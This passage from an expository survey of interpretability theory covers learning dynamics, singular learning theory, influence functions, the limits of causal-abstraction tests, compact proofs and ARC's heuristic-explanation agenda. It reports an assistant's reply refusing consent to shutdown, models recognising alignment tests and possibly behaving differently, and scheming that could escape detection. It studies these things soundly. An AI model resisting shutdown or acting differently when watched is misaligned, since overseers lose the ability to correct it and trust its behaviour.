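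In this partnership, theorists would explain how circuits form and work out when common assumptions in interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features are directions. Interpretability researchers would give the theorists well-defined discoveries to explain, such as induction heads and the circular method for modular addition.

Work on infinitely wide networks already bears on how new concepts form. Depending on how engineers scale the weights, such a network learns in either a "lazy" or a "rich" regime. In the lazy regime, its internal representations barely change, and it learns by combining the features it started with. In the rich regime, it forms new features. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are close to a lazy regime during fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. If so, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad advice would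 mostly change how the model uses its existing features, which would fit Wang and colleagues' account.

### Why strong patterns come first

The simplest solvable case is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row and leaves out the fixed function $\phi$. With two layers of one weight each, it computes $w_2w_1x$. This is the same as multiplying *x* by a single number, $a=w_1w_2$, but the two weights learn differently from one. Suppose that the right value of *a* is *s*, and that the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-a)^2$. If the steps are small, the weights change at the rates

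$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=w_2(s-a),\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=w_1(s-a)$$

Time *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If the two weights start out equal, these equations combine into

$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

At first *a* is tiny, so learning is slow. It speeds up as *a* grows, then slows again as *a* approaches *s*. The early growth rate is about 2*s*, so a larger *s* means faster growth.

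In a full-sized deep linear network, *s* is the strength of one pattern linking inputs to outputs. The patterns are the singular vectors of the input–output correlation matrix, and their strengths are its singular values. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that, with suitable data and starting weights, the network learns each pattern independently. The table gives the solution for two patterns, both starting from *a* = 0.001.

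| Time | Strong pattern (*s* = 4) | Weak pattern (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

The network has almost finished learning the strong pattern before it makes visible progress on the weak one. A single layer, which follows $da/dt=s-a$, would instead reach half of each pattern's strength at the same time, about $t=0.69$, if it started from zero.

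Suppose a network has to predict the properties of living things. It should learn the difference between plants and animals before the difference between two breeds of dog, because the first affects many properties of many examples and is therefore a stronger pattern. This comes close to explaining how a particular piece of knowledge arises, since it predicts what the network will learn and when. But someone has to calculate the patterns from the data first, and a deep linear network can learn only linear relationships. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions first. Nobody has a comparable list of patterns for the beliefs or goals of a language model.

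### Degeneracy and stages of training

In the two-weight network, weights of 1 and 4 give the same outputs as weights of 2 and 2. The weights can move between these settings without changing what the network computes, a property called degeneracy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) attributes degeneracy in deep networks to symmetries, redundant parameters and this kind of freedom of scale. Classical statistics usually assumes that each setting of the parameters gives a different model. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, covers models for which this assumption fails.

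Its main tool for studying training is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, which researchers introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). It measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) sets out,

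$$V(\varepsilon)\approx \varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

up to a constant factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and *m* is a whole number that is 1 in the simplest cases. The table shows three possible losses for a network with two weights, each with its minimum at zero.

| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | LLC | Shrinkage when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | A disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 100-fold |
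| $w_1^2$ | A strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| $w_1^4$ | A strip of width $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | About 3-fold |

Without degeneracy, the LLC is half the number of weights, as in the first row. A lower value means that the solution needs less precise weights, and in this sense it is simpler. In Bayesian learning from *n* examples, the favoured solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

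$$nL+\lambda\log n$$

where *L* is its loss. If two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning therefore prefers the one with the lower LLC.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives the LLC and loss of different solutions for a small network that stores features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five features in a pentagon, with an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069. Another arranges six in a hexagon, with an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. With 200 examples, the formula gives about 51 for the pentagon and 55 for the hexagon, and the lower value favours the simpler pentagon. With 1,000 examples, it gives about 117 and 107, which favours the more accurate hexagon. More data can therefore cause a sudden change from one internal arrangement to another.

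Researchers estimate the LLC of a large network by letting its weights wander randomly around their current values and measuring how much the loss rises on average. If they repeat this throughout training, a change in the estimate can reveal a new stage. The *Basin-Selection* study found that the LLC tracked the start of generalisation in networks that grok.

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a small language model with two attention layers. They divided its training into stages at the points where the LLC levelled off. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and then formed the two heads that complete repeated text. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes related work that used refined versions of the LLC to study how attention heads specialise during training.

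The LLC indicates when something has changed, but because it is a single number, it can't identify what the model has learned. Hoogland and colleagues needed other tests to find the heads. Refined versions of the LLC focus on one part of a network or one kind of data. *Patterning* (2026) goes further by using measures called susceptibilities to connect particular data to internal structure.

In principle, the theory could also explain why a network acquires one goal rather than another. Moving right and reaching the coin earned the coin agent the same reward in training, so the theory would predict the solution with the lower LLC. To test this, researchers would need to find weights for both solutions and compare their LLCs. They would also have to assume that ordinary training favours the same solutions as Bayesian learning. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes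 that the theory of singular models is best understood for Bayesian learning, which developers don't use to train language models.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Influence functions address particular behaviours directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Retraining the model for every example would answer the question more reliably, but it would cost far too much. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of an example *z* on an output *f* is

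$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

This resembles the earlier formula for a single training step, but it includes $H^{-1}$, which accounts for the rest of the training data. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. If moving the weights in some direction would badly worsen the model's answers to many other examples, one new example can't move them far that way.

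For instance, a model that must fit the examples 2, 4 and 6 with one number will settle on their average, 4, if the loss is half the squared error. *H* is 1 here, and a new example of 10 has a gradient of 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence on the answer is 6. Its weight is 1/3, so the formula predicts that the answer will rise by 2, to 6. The true new average is 5.5. If the model had started with 300 examples that average 4, the formula would predict 4.02, which is almost exactly right. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the method as inherently local because it assumes a tiny change in the weight of an example.

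For a model with 52 billion parameters, *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore considered only the feed-forward layers, treated each layer separately and approximated its part of *H* with much smaller matrices. They also searched only a fraction of the training text.

In one test, an AI assistant had refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the training passage that most influenced this reply came from a science fiction story in which a lonely computer called Hal asks its crew to stay. The second most influential passage was about a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. Larger models apparently generalise more from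 the meaning of a text than from its wording.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that such replies come from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. Their result is reasonable evidence about where the words came from, but it doesn't rule out a goal of survival, because a model could also acquire a goal by learning from stories about characters who have it. The researchers also calculated influence for the model before fine-tuning, whereas the assistant had been fine-tuned. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to trace a fine-tuned model's facts and biases back to its pretraining text.

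Grosse and colleagues also found that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. A text that says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would therefore do little to help a model complete a sentence that starts with Paris and should end with the tower. Facts edited with ROME had a similar weakness, which suggests that language models store many facts in only one direction.

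The estimates are often unreliable. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found them fairly accurate for shallow image networks but often wrong for deep ones. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that they "consistently perform poorly in most settings". *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) tested two versions on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and neither found convincing sources for a reply. Repeating one of the calculations with the same settings sometimes gave different results. The model was fairly small, though, and the search covered only 400 examples.

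The classical method for computing influence functions assumes that training has reached a unique best set of weights. Because of degeneracy, there are usually many such sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues instead estimate how the model would change if training put more emphasis on an example while keeping the model close to its current weights and outputs. They expect this to miss major reorganisations, such as the formation of a complex circuit. Influence functions may therefore identify text that strengthens a belief or goal the model already has, but miss the text that first produced it.

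Researchers can check any such attribution directly by retraining. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features behind emergent misalignment, a simpler method than influence functions. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on the same content did after a language model rewrote it as questions and answers. The format or wording therefore mattered as well as the subject, which the researchers discovered only by training on both versions.

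## Whether a complete explanation is possible, and whether it is needed

No one has yet fully explained any language model, not even a one-layer model small enough for researchers to examine every part. Commercial models are thousands of times larger. Researchers disagree about whether better methods could ever produce a complete explanation, how they would recognize one, and whether AI safety depends on having one.

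### The argument that it is possible

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe what would have to be true for interpretability to succeed. Their case comes down to three claims:

1. Trained networks generalise, which means that they do well on inputs they have not seen.
2. A network can generalise only by learning structure that it can reuse.
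3. People can come to understand that structure.

Networks generalise, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain why this requires structure, which they equate with compressibility. Recording the position of an ideal pendulum 100 times a second for an hour produces 360,000 numbers, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce them all. The world is full of such regularities, and they also appear in training data. A network that has learned them can answer questions that were not in the data.

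On this view, the network's internal steps are already an explanation of its outputs, and researchers have to extract that explanation. Their account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's. An account that only produces the same outputs isn't faithful.

The claim that people can understand the structure is the most doubtful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to a system's behaviour, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has yet defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true, but they do argue that interpretability can't succeed if even the weak form is false.

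One objection is that not everything a network does comes from reusable structure. A network can only memorise random training data, because there is no pattern to learn. A language model also has to store a huge number of separate facts that it couldn't work out from a rule, such as the capital of France. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models memorise some answers and sometimes rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

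Memorised facts are not necessarily a problem, though. A phone book can't be compressed much, but it is easy to explain how to look up a number in it. Similarly, if a model stores its facts in a uniform way, researchers could explain how it retrieves them and read individual entries when they need to. Rules of thumb are harder to explain. If a model's behaviour in some area came from 10,000 small rules with no common procedure, a complete explanation would have to list them all, and few people who read it would feel that they understood the behaviour.

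Another objection is that reusable structure may not come in separable parts. The fractured representations in the skull network suggest this, as do the millions of useful connections that remained in Anthropic's one-layer model after its researchers discounted interference weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that the right explanation depends on its purpose, and they quote a maxim that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A perfectly precise explanation would include a lot of noise, so one that leaves out the inseparable structure might be complete enough for monitoring a model. It might not be enough to guarantee how the model will behave, because nobody knows in advance what the omitted structure will do on an unusual input.

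The objection from alien concepts would apply even to a perfectly tidy network. People may already have some of a model's concepts, and could learn others with effort or a good teacher. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the model uses it but no one could translate it into human terms. If alien concepts are common or important in a model, most of its behaviour will stay unexplained however good the tools are.

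People can learn some unfamiliar methods. For example, one network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, which hardly anyone would think of doing, yet the explanation fits on a page. This success may be unrepresentative, because researchers recognised the method from the trigonometry they already knew. A concept unlike any they knew might look like noise to them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare their conjecture to a fact about computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps any sufficiently general intelligence can understand any other, given enough time, notes and tools. The comparison is weakest where it moves from simulation to understanding. Simulating a language model is already possible, but it has not been enough to understand one. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every multiplication in the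 model, and would understand it no better at the end.

### Testing the methods on a known machine

Even if a complete explanation exists, researchers still need methods that can find it, and one way to judge a method is to try it on a machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

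A good explanation of the processor was already known. The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers, which are small stores for numbers. The registers and the adder are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A few transistors were necessary for only one game because they perform simple operations, such as addition, that the games use differently. A careless researcher could have wrongly concluded from this result that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

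Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals did better, because some of these matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them did not reveal how the processor carries out an instruction.

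Interpretability researchers use methods similar to these when they ablate a component or label a feature by the text that activates it. The study is a good reason to distrust such evidence on its own. It is a weaker reason to expect interpretability to fail, because Jonas and Kording deliberately applied the methods naively and simulated only the start of each game. They thought that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating one operation, and interpretability researchers often study a network on one narrow task.

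Jonas and Kording also did not try to confirm a proposed algorithm by swapping its intermediate values. They expected a hypothesis about the right structure to be hard to think of but fairly easy to test, though work on neural networks has since shown that testing is hard too.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One way is to test that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to test whether only the first is 1, test whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either test passes.

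The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per circuit that fitted the activations, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 placements that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm. When they trained other networks and increased the width of each hidden layer from two to five units, the median number of explanations from the circuit method rose from 38 to about 910,000.

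These counts exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so the tests could rule out few explanations. Méloux and colleagues also counted the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network can do the same calculation twice. When they trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Language models do far more than four things, so they may have fewer competing explanations. Still, two different algorithms perfectly passed the same test, which researchers also use on much larger networks.

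Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to cover all of the network's states, with a reason given for anything it leaves out. VPD's rule about removing unneeded parts in any combination is a step toward such tests.

A single explanation may not be necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants only to predict and control a model might be able to use either of two explanations, provided they agree on every input. But "the model tells the truth" and "the model tells the truth when someone might check" could agree on every input researchers have tried and still differ on others.

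Sun and Toneva avoid part of the problem by testing whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They alter the parts of each network that don't affect a task, producing variants that should all use the same algorithm. If comparing activations can't distinguish one network's variants from the other network, the two probably share an algorithm.

Sun and Toneva tried this on sentences such as "Ana and Tom were at the market, and Ana gave a melon to", which a model should complete with "Tom". On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between the families. Researchers might therefore be able to study a small model in place of a large one. But to know which parts they could alter, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had found, so their results depend on those circuits being right.

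### When the mapping does the work

A swap test needs a mapping between the network's activations and the variables in the proposed algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which re-express the activations in new coordinates, but the theory of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is not limited in some way, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that does the task. Passing the test would then be no evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

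The assumptions are that someone could list all the possible inputs, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that suitable activations in any layer can produce any output. The network must also have enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must do the task correctly.

The earlier example of adding three numbers illustrates why this happens. Suppose a network adds the last two numbers first, but a researcher believes it starts with the first two. A powerful enough mapping can compute all three numbers from the activations, add the first two itself, and output the sum as the intermediate value *S*. When the researcher replaces *S* with 10 from another input, the mapping adds the third number, 3, and produces whatever activations make the network answer 13. The researcher's false theory gets a perfect score because the mapping has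 done the addition.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used the task with two names and tested the algorithm that tracks the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as the mapping, they got a perfect score on language models of 31 to 410 million parameters that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

The results also indicate that a high score with a simple mapping is some evidence that the model has learned something like the algorithm. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A mapping with eight layers scored almost perfectly both before and throughout training. Mappings with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and linear mappings came close to one only when training was complete.

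The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. In the experiments, though, the mappings did work on examples that Sutter and colleagues had held out. They describe the result as a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear mappings will miss anything that a network stores non-linearly, but those who allow more complex mappings have no principled way to decide where to set the limit. There is good evidence that networks do store some things non-linearly.

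### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Someone who understands how a machine works can often show that it will work without trying every case. For example, we can prove that inserting numbers one at a time, each in its correct place, sorts a list of any length. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to grade explanations of neural networks. A good explanation should lead to a short proof that the network is accurate.

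Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 52 gets nearly 12 times as much as 50. It then copies the numbers it attends to, and the largest dominates the answer.

The longest proof runs the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on a related input with four, so a proof needs to check only the inputs with three or fewer. For any part of the network whose function the explanation doesn't cover, the proof has to use the worst-case behavior.

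| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with cruder estimates of the remaining error | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks were about 99.9 per cent accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs rest on simplified descriptions, and anything those descriptions leave out weakens it. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely. A false or incomplete explanation therefore measurably weakens the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can apply this method to causal explanations from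 any source. The method should also penalise the kind of mapping that Sutter and colleagues describe, because any computation done by the mapping would lengthen the proof.

The main obstacle is small errors that follow no pattern. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of 1 or −1 at random. The total error will usually be around 10 in either direction, because most errors cancel. If the correct answer leads by 30, the network will almost never make a mistake. But a proof has to allow for a total error of 100 unless it shows why the errors won't all have the same sign, and there may be no reason other than chance.

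Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each matrix involved in attention separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. This is the objection about tangled structure again, but here its effect can be measured, in a network far simpler than any language model.

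### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, responds by seeking estimates instead of proofs. A heuristic explanation lets an algorithm treat parts of a network as independent unless the explanation includes a reason not to. In the example with 100 errors, the algorithm would estimate the total at about 10, as a sensible person would.

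ARC wants such estimates because some failures are too rare to find by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, so developers would need to run the model on about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure it. If they knew about the three conditions, they could measure each one separately with about 3 million runs in total.

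From this idea, ARC developed the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling could in the same time. With time for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, the squared error should satisfy

$$(\text{estimate}-\text{true average})^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}$$

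where Var is the variance of the network's output. For a yes-or-no output that is evenly split, the variance is 0.25, so with time for 10,000 runs the estimate should be within 0.005 of the truth.

An explanation could meet this condition by just stating the answer, so ARC requires one explanation to support accurate estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The algorithm that makes these estimates must also be mechanistic, which ARC has not fully defined. Suppose an algorithm's initial estimate of the network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs it is run on. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic algorithm would correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs until the explanation gave a reason to expect the same result on other inputs.

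ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would read them instead. The plan therefore doesn't rely on the claim that people can come to understand a network's structure, and it could still work if the network's concepts were alien to us. If it did work, developers could have a complete explanation of a model and a reliable estimate of how often it would do something terrible, while still not knowing how it thinks. ARC hopes to train models until that estimate is acceptably small.

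The evidence for the principle so far comes from much simpler problems. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk on ARC's work, methods that use a network's internals can beat plain sampling at estimating rare outputs. In 2025, ARC reported a mechanistic algorithm that competes with sampling on several problems with random structure, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. None of these problems involves a trained language model. Someone would also have to find the explanations, which ARC conjectures could be done with no more computing power than training used. That would at most roughly double the computing power needed to produce a model.

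*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether the search would pick out the right parts of a network to explain. Scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, might contribute nothing to the model's performance in training, so a search focused on performance could miss it. The search would have to explain scheming reliably without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance. A member of ARC replied in 2026 that the organisation had much clearer answers to most of these questions than in 2025, but that critics might not find them more comforting.

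A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked its ideas but wanted ARC to concentrate on improving and checking the assumptions behind existing analyses instead of seeking a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since work on heuristic explanations began. It has kept its larger goal, though, and in *Returning to ARC* its executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations an "ambitious bet".

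### Checking behaviour instead

Under the supervisability principle, efforts to explain a model's internals are misdirected, because developers can compare a model's behaviour with human behaviour but have no such standard for a feature or a circuit. A researcher who finds a direction in the activations that seems to represent honesty still has to check it against what the model does.

This is a strong argument for putting behaviour first when developers can recognise bad behaviour and it happens often enough to find. It is weaker for rare failures. If a model passes 3 million independent tests, developers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a million times, but only on inputs like the ones they tested. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also behave differently in use, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

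The effability principle also has a practical weakness. Yudkowsky expects each deep insight into how an AI thinks to depend on the last, so he thinks adding researchers would not speed up the work much. He concludes that this work should be among the first alignment research to start. By the same reasoning, it may not finish in time, and developers who have to release a model next month will judge it by its behaviour whichever principle they prefer.

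The two approaches can also support each other. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that one of its models often recognised alignment tests. They weakened the internal representations linked to that recognition and reran the tests to see how the model would behave when it was less aware of being tested. This did not require a complete explanation of the model, but they did have to find the right representations.

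### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

People in the dispute disagree about what to do next, but almost all of them agree that current understanding is poor. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's opacity. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false.

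Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an April 2025 essay for a rapid effort to develop something like a brain scan for AI. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. This would not require a complete explanation, just as a doctor can use a scan to find a tumour without knowing how the brain works. He was optimistic about the science but worried that very powerful AI would arrive first. In the 2026 AuditBench results, an investigator did best with a tool that used only prompts, which suggests that the goal is still some way off.

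Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite in May 2025. They say neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to compress a terabyte of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They think years of mechanistic research have produced little of practical use. They would rather work from the top down, finding and controlling broad patterns in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, and leave the small parts unexplained.

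Their argument is strong against holding a whole model in mind, but weaker against explaining one in pieces. No one holds a whole operating system in mind either, but engineers can understand any part of it when they need to. Researchers studying circuits and subcomponents are trying to find out whether a trained network can be divided like that. Top-down methods also share a problem with steering and probes, which can change or predict behaviour without establishing the model's beliefs or goals.

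In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, a goal it had worked on for years. It now starts with a specific safety problem, chooses a task on which it can measure progress, and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting the model. Its members still study models' internals, but they want evidence at each stage that the work is useful. Researchers who take this approach may work on easier problems if nobody can measure progress on the most worrying failures, such as a model that hides its goals well.

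Leo Gao of OpenAI, who helped develop weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious aim in the same month. He pointed to circuits that had become simpler and passed stricter tests, including those in his own team's models. This is real progress, but so far only in small models, and weight-sparse training still takes a great deal of compute.

Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI support interpretability but think it is very far behind. In If Anyone Builds It, they guess that the field is only between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to being able to handle AI's big problems. They once told a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to, and would still recommend it. They also guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 per cent as much money.

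A 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce helps explain why they are both enthusiastic and pessimistic. AI models of the time often treated 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked inside a small Llama model as it made this mistake and found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly, but he noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

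The estimate is an admitted guess, and its upper and lower ends differ by a factor of 100. It also depends on what the big problems are. Transluce's researchers knew what was wrong with the model's answer, so they could stop once they found the cause and leave most of the network unexplained. Someone who wants to show that a model has no hidden goal has no such stopping point, because the goal could be in any part not yet explained.
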